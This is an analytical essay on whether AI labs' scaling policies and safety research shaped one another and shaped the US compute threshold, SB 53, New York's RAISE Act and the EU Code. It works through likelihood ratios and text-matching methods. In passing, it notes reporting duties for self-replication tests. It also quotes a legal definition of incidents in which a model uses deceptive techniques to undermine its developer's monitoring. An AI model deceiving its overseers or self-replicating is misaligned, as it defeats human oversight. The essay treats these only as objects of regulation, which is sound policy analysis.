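Political scientists have long studied how policies spread between governments. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments choose among policies without knowing how well each will work. In one version, a government learns only from its own experience. In the other, it also learns from its neighbours' experiments. The two versions produce many of the same patterns, so much of the evidence that scholars had accepted as proof of diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Similar problems arise when studying how policies spread between companies.

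Governments that face the same problem can adopt policies one after another without imitating each other, because they differ in how soon they act. The government that is most worried, or has the least to lose, acts first. Others act when the problem becomes serious enough for them, so the first looks like a leader and the rest like followers. Their policies will also look alike if the problem has only a few sensible solutions.

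The AI companies faced several of the same pressures in 2023. Their models were becoming more capable at about the same time, and they had made similar promises to the White House in July. The UK government then asked them about their policies, and Karnofsky was privately encouraging companies to adopt if-then commitments. Anthropic's founders had made safety central to the company's identity, so it could well have been first with a framework even without outside scrutiny.

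The order of publication is only weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the two competitors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after September 2023 each competitor had a 20% chance per month of publishing a framework for its own reasons. The probability that both would publish within eight months is then (1 − 0.8⁸)² ≈ 0.69. If Anthropic's example raised the monthly chance to 30%, the probability would be (1 − 0.7⁸)² ≈ 0.89. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which would raise a 50% belief in Anthropic's influence to only 56%. The matching labels in OpenAI's framework and the matching buffer in Google DeepMind's are much better evidence than the dates.

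Volden, Ting and Carpenter's distinction suggests that a better test is whether later adopters respond to how a policy has worked for others. In December 2023 OpenAI could copy Anthropic's policy but had no results to learn from, because the policy was three months old and none of Anthropic's models had reached ASL-3. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic, some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. If they did so because Anthropic had found them workable, that would be learning in the strict sense, though a company worried about the same weapons might have built them anyway.

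### Who loosened first

Revisions offer another test, because a company that follows a leader in tightening its policy might also follow in relaxing it. Anthropic appears to have relaxed its policy before OpenAI did. The first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), widened this exception considerably. Under that version, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would also make the case to the US government for regulation.

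OpenAI added a similar clause exactly six months later. It said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the situation had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

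| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Widens the exception for competitors without equivalent safeguards |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Adds an exception for competitors; stops tracking persuasion |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pause commitment; makes the strictest safeguards recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic's exception came first, so OpenAI could have copied it, but the conditions differ. OpenAI promised public acknowledgement and a comparison with the competitor, while Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation. OpenAI could also have thought of its exception independently, because each company had an obvious reason to want one: strict safeguards put a company at a disadvantage when competitors do without them.

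The removal of persuasion attracted more attention. Fortune (2025) reported that one critic complained on X that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the framework updated. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its own usage rules. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had included persuasion in its first framework, so the removal made the three companies' frameworks more alike. OpenAI returned to the subject in its 2026 governance framework, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. That framework covers "harmful manipulation", but without defined levels.

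OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons before Anthropic did. Its original category had covered them along with chemical and biological weapons, but its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracks only the biological and chemical kinds. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks ten months later without giving a reason. It may have followed OpenAI, or both may have concluded that these weapons were a less urgent concern. OpenAI later explained that the necessary knowledge is largely classified and the materials are hard to obtain, and this reasoning would have applied equally to Anthropic.

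Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had implied that it would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer does. Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place but turned the strongest protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the industry, which it would no longer promise to carry out alone. In exchange, it promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

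According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the required safeguards could be very costly. Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but became more positive on closer study, particularly because they thought the published goals and risk reports would make the company more transparent. They still worried that other companies, many of which they believed had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In the new policy, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at comparable cost.

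OpenAI had not followed Anthropic's retreat by 28 May 2026, when it published its governance framework. This was 93 days after the third version of Anthropic's framework, about the same gap as between the two companies' first frameworks in 2023. OpenAI (2026) still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and rules out deploying a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. But OpenAI wrote the document to show compliance with the law, so it would be an unlikely place to announce weaker commitments.

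## The US compute threshold and the funding of its advisers

The executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 set a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model, whereas company frameworks base theirs on what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls the order's threshold the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Its figure, 10^26 operations, had already appeared in advice to Congress. Politico later reported that researchers at RAND, a think tank, had helped to draft the order's reporting rules, in a year when RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy. Neither the shared number nor the shared funder is strong evidence of where the order's threshold came from.

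### What the order counted and what it required

The order's figure is the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's whole training run. People often mistake it for a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, for example, described the European Union's version as a count of operations per second.

According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models that learn mainly from biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. Anyone with a computing cluster above a certain size also had to report it, and there the order did use a speed: a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would complete a reportable training run in

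10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

or in about five weeks at a third of its maximum.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any findings on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. ARC's test of GPT-4 also examined self-replication.

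The threshold only determined who had to report. The order did not require a company to pass any test or to hold back a model that failed one.

Officials had practical reasons to choose computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* points out that it is easy to estimate before training, that it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and that outsiders can verify it. The 10^26 figure was provisional and applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, which the Secretary was also to keep up to date. The following March, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) noted that no model to date had used that much computation.

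### Earlier appearances of the figure

Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 twice in an appendix to their paper on regulating frontier AI. They wrote that one simple approach would be to cover any general model trained with more than some amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". A page later they suggested a blanket exemption for models below the same amount, "(say) 1E26 FLOP", and estimated that this much computation would cost nearly $100 million or more. They said they had no definite recommendation. They warned that models below a fixed figure would become more capable as algorithms improved, and suggested lowering the figure over time by a formula.

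The paper came out in July 2023, but its authors kept revising it, apparently into November, so only the July version can show that their example came before the order.

Alstott (2023), *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, gives a firmer date. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, presented this testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, 41 days before Biden signed the order. He proposed requiring developers of powerful models to protect them from theft, and suggested a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, "several times larger than any AI system made before". Alstott had earlier worked at the White House, in the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council.

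No similar record links the paper by Anderljung and colleagues to the White House. None of its authors listed a government employer, but that doesn't rule out that some of them worked at the White House or advised officials while the order was being drafted. An author could have brought the figure to the drafters, but so could anyone who had read the paper or heard Alstott's testimony.

### How distinctive is 10^26?

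Someone who knew nothing about AI might consider the match between these texts nearly conclusive evidence of borrowing. Suppose (all the numbers here are illustrative) that a drafter was equally likely to pick any digit from 1 to 9 followed by 23 to 27 zeros. That makes 45 candidates, so the chance of independently choosing 10^26 would be 1/45, or about 0.022. If a drafter who borrowed the figure had a 0.9 chance of keeping it exactly, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9 / 0.022, or about 40, which would raise a 50% probability of borrowing to about 98%.

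But drafters like round numbers, and a government that wants to cover the next generation of models without burdening the current one needs a threshold just above the compute used to train the largest existing model. A common estimate for GPT-4 was about 2 × 10^25 operations. The next power of ten is 10^26, five times as high, which agrees with Alstott's "several times larger". If an independent drafter with this aim had a 0.6 chance of choosing 10^26, the comparison would be very different.

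| View of the independent drafter | Chance of 10^26 if borrowed | Chance if independent | Ratio | Probability of borrowing, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks any of 45 figures at random | 0.9 | 0.022 | 40 | 98% |
| Wants a round number just above GPT-4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |

The second row is much closer to how people write rules, so the figure is weak evidence that one text borrowed from another. It also can't show whether the source was Anderljung and colleagues or Alstott, since both had used it.

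Neither text contains the order's more distinctive details. Anderljung and colleagues write "FLOP" and Alstott writes "operations", while the order has "integer or floating-point operations". Neither proposes a separate threshold for biological data. Alstott did call for reports on large clusters, but his example was a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. That matches the order's 10^20 operations per second only if each chip performs 10^16, which is more than the leading chips of 2023 could do. Whoever wrote the technical conditions did more than copy a published proposal, though the same people may have been involved in both.

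### RAND's part in the order

Politico's reporting is better evidence than the number. Bordelon (2023) reported both of its main stories and published the first, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, on 13 October, 17 days before the order. He had obtained an email dated 19 April in which Alstott circulated a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Alstott wrote that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not final.

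Bordelon does not mention a compute figure in the plan. If the plan had one, Alstott was using it about three months before Anderljung and colleagues published, and the dates of the public texts would give the wrong order.

Politico's second story appeared in December. Its summary, which Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reprinted, called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the new reporting requirements. According to Best of AI, the story relied on an AI researcher's account and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of the order, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that Politico had reported that Alstott and colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the threshold (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

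RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, acknowledged that RAND staff had a role in drafting the order, as CryptoRank reported, and described sharing research with policymakers as RAND's ordinary work. Cruz complained that RAND had then tried to minimise this role by describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. This is compatible with Hiday's statement, because Matheny's staff could have helped without him.

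The disagreement is about what kind of help RAND gave. The AI researcher told Politico, in a passage that Liberty Nation quotes, that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" and had gone beyond helping the administration with its own priorities. If so, the reporting rule may well have come from RAND. But if the White House had already decided to collect reports and asked RAND for workable language, RAND only supplied the details. RAND's admission that it took part fits both accounts, but the first depends largely on a single unnamed person.

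Cruz also overstated the match when he claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's September testimony. Alstott wanted developers to meet security standards and undergo an independent assessment, and he suggested that the government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. The order asked companies to describe their security and report their own test results. It covered the subjects he raised but left out his most demanding proposals, as one would expect if officials had treated RAND's advice as one input among several.

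The White House certainly heard from others too. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* profiles Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the administration's AI strategy. In spring 2023 he invited three experts to the White House, including Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and well-known critic of the technology industry. Such meetings could explain why the White House wanted to act on AI, but they are unlikely to have produced a figure for training compute.

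### The grants and the replies

Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy made grants to several organisations that advise the government on AI, and one to OpenAI.

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million | 2017 | AI safety, according to the funder |
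| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 | Founding the centre |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Further support |
| Horizon fellowship | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | First group of fellows |
| RAND | $5.5 million | April 2023 | Risks from advanced AI |
| RAND | $10 million | May 2023 | Biosecurity |

Matheny could spend both RAND grants at his discretion. He had been CSET's founding director, and he held several White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. While at the White House, he hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules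 and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

Through a separate fellowship programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created, paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow in their office, although one office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Fortune (2023) described this as Open Philanthropy "covertly wielding influence" across Washington. The payments and placements are well documented, but they do not show what any fellow persuaded a senator to do, or that any fellow helped draft the executive order.

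All three organisations defended themselves to Politico. Hiday said RAND had strict rules to prevent funders from influencing its analysis. Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. However, Open Philanthropy had said in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

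Critics also saw a commercial motive. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that a licensing system would entrench companies like Anthropic and OpenAI because few others could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules aimed at the largest models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any return on the investment to his philanthropic work. The order did not require licences, and Anthropic was not obviously asking for them, since its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023.

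### Karnofsky's positions

Holden Karnofsky, who held several relevant positions within a few years, connects the funder with the history of scaling policies more directly than anyone at RAND does.

| Date | Position | Connection with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Until April 2024 | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy, then its chief executive and later its director of AI strategy | His organisation funded RAND, CSET and Horizon |
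| 2023 | Collaborator with METR | Helped to define and promote responsible scaling policies |
| From April 2024 | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank | Published his paper on if-then commitments that September |
| From about autumn 2024 | Adviser to Anthropic | Helped it to carry out and improve its scaling policy |
| From January 2025 | Anthropic employee | Led the rewriting of the policy that took effect in February 2026 |

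Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with Dario Amodei, its chief executive. He disclosed his wife's equity in Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2023, eight months before Politico wrote about the family. But readers would not always have seen this disclosure. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, thank him by name in their paper but do not mention his connections.

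These positions matter most for capability thresholds. The same person worked on METR's original post, the Carnegie paper and the later versions of Anthropic's policy, which partly explains any agreement among them. They should not count as three independent endorsements.

His connection with the compute threshold is much weaker. It consists of that acknowledgement, which also names his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, and his employer's grants to RAND. Both grants date from shortly after he began his leave of absence on 8 March 2023, so he may have had little to do with the final decisions, although he could have discussed the grants earlier. His published work on thresholds is about tests of what models can do.

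### Why grants don't show that a funder changed anyone's mind

Funders tend to support people they agree with, so a match between a funder's views and its grantees' views can be misleading. Suppose 100 researchers work on AI policy, and 30 of them already favour compute thresholds. A funder that also favours thresholds gives grants to 20 of the researchers, including 18 of those 30, without changing anyone's mind.

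| | Favour thresholds | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a grant | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| Did not | 12 | 80 | 15% |

Grant recipients are six times as likely as non-recipients to favour thresholds, although none of them changed their view because of the money. Shalizi and Thomas described the same problem for friends and co-authors, where it is hard to tell whether people influenced each other or were already alike.

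The evidence about RAND fits a funder choosing people who already shared its views at least as well as it fits a funder changing their views. By 19 April 2023, dozens of congressional staff already had a detailed licensing plan from Alstott. RAND received its first grant that month. Alstott had probably held these views for some time, since few people write and circulate such a plan within days of their employer receiving a grant. Matheny had worked on the risks of technology at CSET and in the White House before he ran RAND. Bordelon describes both men as effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy has close ties to the same movement.

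*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a community in which researchers and donors developed a common culture over two decades, starting with small research groups in the early 2000s. A donor and a recipient in such a community may agree because both learned their views from the same books and colleagues.

A funding tie is also less informative when most of the available experts have one. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found that most of the city's new AI policy groups had links to effective altruism, with Moskovitz among their funders. If, say, 70% of the people competent to draft a compute threshold worked somewhere that received Open Philanthropy money, a White House that chose advisers purely for competence would still have picked one with such a tie 70% of the time.

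The money may still have had an effect. A grant can pay for more staff, testimony and time with officials, so that a view its holders would have held anyway reaches more people. The Washington Examiner similarly noted that donors often back people who already agree with them, and that this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more presence in policy debates. RAND's rule against interference by funders does not address this effect, because a funder that chooses grantees who already agree with it has no need to interfere.

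Evidence of persuasion could be a researcher who opposed or ignored compute thresholds before a grant and supported them afterwards, when similar researchers without grants did not. Comparing successful applicants with those who narrowly missed a grant would give stronger evidence. To assess influence through amplification, one would need to know what RAND's staff could have done in the summer of 2023 without the $15.5 million, and whether anyone else would have sent the White House a draft.

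### The figure after the order

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, about three months after the order, and it also used a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed added a second condition, that the model cost at least $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The pairing of 10^26 operations with $100 million also appears in a footnote to the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. This match is slightly better evidence of a link to the paper than the first number alone, but far weaker than a match between two unrelated figures would be, because the second figure follows from the first. At the prices they used, a dollar bought about 10^18 operations, so anyone who priced 10^26 operations would have arrived at roughly $100 million, which is also a conveniently round sum.

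The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024 with a threshold of 10^25 operations. ABC News described the EU as following Biden's lead. The EU may have taken the general approach from Biden's order, but it evidently chose its own number. GPT-4's training compute is usually estimated at between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the European rule covered models already on the market, while the American one did not. This supports the view that lawmakers chose a power of ten based on which models they wanted to cover.

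Critics thought any such figure was arbitrary. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model trained with 10^26 operations. The order only required reports, so it would not have prevented anyone from training that model, but the objection is stronger against laws that attach further duties to the number. California used 10^26 again in SB 53 in 2025.

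By then, President Donald Trump had revoked the order, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 he signed another order, which includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's. Under the new order, the government will identify "covered frontier models" with a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any mandatory licence. Federal policy now selects models by capability, although California still starts by counting computing operations.

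## Citations and borrowed wording in laws and codes of 2025 and 2026

When Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026, it wrote that the principles behind voluntary company standards, including its own policy, had "helped to inform the development of early AI policy". Its examples were California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Williams and Freund, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, went further and called the company frameworks "a foundation" for regulation in all three places. Neither text cites a drafting record.

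These claims could refer to a company's legal duty to write and publish a framework, or to its duty to stop or add safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic took on both duties voluntarily in its 2023 policy, so a law could derive from one part of that policy without the other.

### What each text requires

SB 53 applies its main duties to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and applying mitigations based on the results.

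California gives legal force to a company's if-then commitments but lets the company decide what they are. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model able to guide a novice to a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. If it releases the model without them, it has broken its own framework and can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a summary that legislative staff wrote for senators. The company can also rewrite the framework. A clause requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

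The EU's Code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In a template for company frameworks, METR (2025) quotes one of the Code's basic requirements, a "high-level description" of how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. METR interprets this as covering five of the Code's commitments. In one of them, signatories agree to develop or release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they write themselves, and otherwise to add safeguards or hold the model back before going ahead.

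New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill on 19 December after negotiating changes. A follow-up law made these changes, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

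The follow-up law replaced the whole article that contained the ban. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the new article's headings cover topics such as transparency, reporting, disclosure and rulemaking. Legislators took much of its text from California's law, which does not ban deployment, so the new article almost certainly has no ban either.

| Text | Framework | Rule on stopping |
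|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024 | Adopt a safety and security protocol before training | No release at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Adopt a safety and security protocol | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Write a framework with risk tiers | Proceed only if the company judges the risks acceptable |
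| SB 53, September 2025 | Write, follow and publish a framework that covers thresholds | Only what the company's own framework promises |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 version | Write and publish a framework | Apparently the same as in California |

### The sources that California acknowledged

Laws seldom have footnotes, but two of the 16 findings that open SB 53 credit a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom convened the group after he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led it, and it published its final report in June 2025. Cuéllar was also president of the Carnegie Endowment, which had published Karnofsky's paper on if-then commitments nine months earlier. That link shows only that the group had easy access to the paper.

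The dates are consistent with the credit. The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025, by 37 votes to none. The report came out in June, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists the duty to publish frameworks among the changes the Assembly made afterwards. The wording is better evidence. The working group named three risks with growing evidence: "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". A finding in SB 53 lists the same three risks in the same order and in nearly the same words. The dangers of AI can be listed in dozens of ways, so whoever drafted this finding had very probably read the report.

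SB 53's sponsors, the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, described the borrowing in more detail. In a letter reproduced in the floor analysis, the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53", although it endorsed no specific legislation. They traced the provisions on internal use of models and on cybersecurity to the report. They wrote that other required elements mirror the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on how much they disclose. They did not trace any element to METR or Anthropic.

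The letter describes an earlier draft, though, in which companies would report incidents to the Attorney General. The final law has them report to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The letter also traces paragraph (c)(3) of the framework section to the report's discussion of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In the enacted law, that paragraph merely allows a company to publish the required information as part of a longer document. Matching the letter's clause numbers to the final text would therefore link the report to the wrong provision.

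The number of references depends heavily on the counting rule. The table counts only explicit names, once for each finding in the law and once for each passage that the sponsors quote in their letter. The 2023 papers are Shevlane et al. on testing and Anderljung et al. on regulation.

| Source named | SB 53's findings | Sponsors' letter |
|---|---|---|
| California working group or its report | 2 | 7 |
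| METR or ARC Evals | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 |
| The 2023 papers | 0 | 0 |

A looser rule would also count references to company practice in general, of which there are four. One finding states that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks "as an industry best practice". The sponsors appeal three times to what companies already do or have promised to do. Anthropic and ARC Evals started this practice, but none of the four references names either.

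The floor analysis also lists 48 supporters of the bill, including its sponsors, and eight opponents. The supporters include AI safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but not METR or Anthropic. Such lists record formal positions, so an organisation missing from one could still have talked to the drafters.

### Citations that come after the decision

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, had good reason to cite the report, whatever part it played in the drafting. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and then chosen the experts for the working group, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature on the new bill. Newsom would find it awkward to veto a bill that carried out his own working group's recommendations.

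Officials sometimes decide what to do and then cite research that supports it. Researchers who study how officials use evidence call this symbolic or political use, and distinguish it from instrumental use, in which the research settles a particular decision. The citations can look the same in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wiener had a 95% chance of citing the report if it was the source of his framework clause, and an 85% chance if he already had the clause in mind. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so the citation would raise the probability that the report was the source from 50% to only 53%.

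Wiener's SB 1047, which predates the working group, would have required developers to adopt safety and security protocols, so the duty to have a written safety plan did not originate in the group's report. The report's influence is easier to see in what Wiener left out of SB 53, including SB 1047's ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, its shutdown mechanisms and its compulsory audits. The remaining provisions mostly required disclosure, which the working group had emphasised.

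If SB 1047 is the closer source, the scaling policies may have influenced the law through it. Wiener introduced that bill about five months after Anthropic published its policy. The online post *Anthropic’s Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* cites SB 1047's protocols as one sign that Anthropic's policy was probably a "substantial catalyst". The post also criticises Anthropic for presenting the policy misleadingly, so it is not simply promotion. But its only evidence is that the bill came after the policy, and by early 2024 Wiener could have taken the idea of a written safety plan from several places, including the July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues.

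Influence can also leave no citation. An official may absorb an idea from conversations, briefings or years of reading and come to regard it as common sense, which researchers call conceptual use. Such influence would be easy to miss here because legislators rarely name a company or a small non-profit in a statute, even when they have copied from it. METR's absence from SB 53 is therefore almost equally likely whether or not its work shaped the law.

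Interviews could help with both problems if the interviewer asked drafters about particular clauses before showing them any list of possible sources. To answer "Why does this clause mention thresholds in tiers?", a drafter has to reconstruct what happened, while "Did METR's work influence you?" is easy to answer without doing so. The interviewer could then compare the answers with the citations to see how often a cited source had changed anything, and how often an uncited source had.

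### Finding copied language

The final RAISE Act is a much simpler case because New York copied whole passages from California. Researchers have automated the search for such copying, usually in two steps. First, a program ignores capitalization and punctuation, splits each bill into short overlapping runs of words, and picks out bills that share many runs. A second program lines up those bills word by word, allowing for small changes, with a method that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It adds points for matching words, deducts points for differences, and reports the highest-scoring passages.

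One sentence is enough to show how this works. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act both contain a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. The sentence has 40 words in each, and 39 of them are the same. California's version joins its two halves with "but", and New York's has "and". A 40-word sentence contains 36 overlapping runs of five words, and the changed word falls in five of them:

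shared runs = 36 − 5 = 31

overlap = 31 / (36 + 36 − 31) ≈ 76%

One substituted word lowers the overlap by about a quarter. It lowers the alignment score much less. With two points for each match and one point off for each mismatch, the pair scores 39 × 2 − 1 = 77 out of a possible 80. A researcher who relied on short runs alone could miss a passage that a copyist had edited lightly throughout, since changing one word in every five would leave no run intact.

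The definitions match too. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's definition of a safety incident, which includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to undermine monitoring. All 43 words of that clause appear in SB 53, including the exception for behaviour that an evaluation was designed to provoke.

Long matches aren't always significant, however. SB 53 defines a company's affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. Lawyers have used nearly the same formula for decades, notably in securities law, and two AI laws that share it may have nothing else in common. To separate copying from stock phrasing, a program must give less weight to phrases that are common in a large collection of older laws on other subjects. A simple weight is ln(N / n), where N is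 the number of laws in the collection and n is the number that contain the phrase. If 2,000 laws out of 10,000 contained the affiliate formula and one contained the clause on deception (these figures are invented), the weights would be 1.6 and 9.2.

A researcher also needs every version of each bill, with dates. The two versions of New York's RAISE Act share a name and a place in the state's code, Article 44-B, but most of the Californian language entered with the second. Legislators introduced that version on 6 January 2026, 99 days after SB 53 became law. Someone who knew only that New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, would wrongly conclude that California had copied New York. Ziosi and colleagues' statement that SB 53 inspired New York's framework is true only of the final text.

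The drafting record makes it unlikely that the matching words came from a common source, such as a draft that the same advocates sent to both states. The words alone could not rule this out. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the January changes replaced much of the bill's text with that of California's law, SB 53. Newsom had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York kept some rules of its own, including a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, where California allows 15 days in ordinary cases.

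New York's original bill also drew on a Californian bill, but a different one, SB 1047. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025) describes its requirement for a "safety and security protocol", the term used in SB 1047. Like SB 1047, it banned the release of models with unreasonable risks and covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but together they are hard to explain unless New York's drafters worked from SB 1047.

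These methods detect shared wording, so they miss rephrased ideas. They would probably find very little in common between SB 53 and Anthropic's first policy. Even the definitions of catastrophe differ, since California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, is far below Anthropic's. That is good evidence that California did not copy the policy's text, but much weaker evidence about whether its drafters took the idea of a published framework from the companies.

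### Do the laws descend from scaling policies?

Karnofsky argued about this with a critic in an online discussion of Anthropic's 2026 revision, which he led. The critic was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, because *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes another of the critic's comments under Habryka's name.

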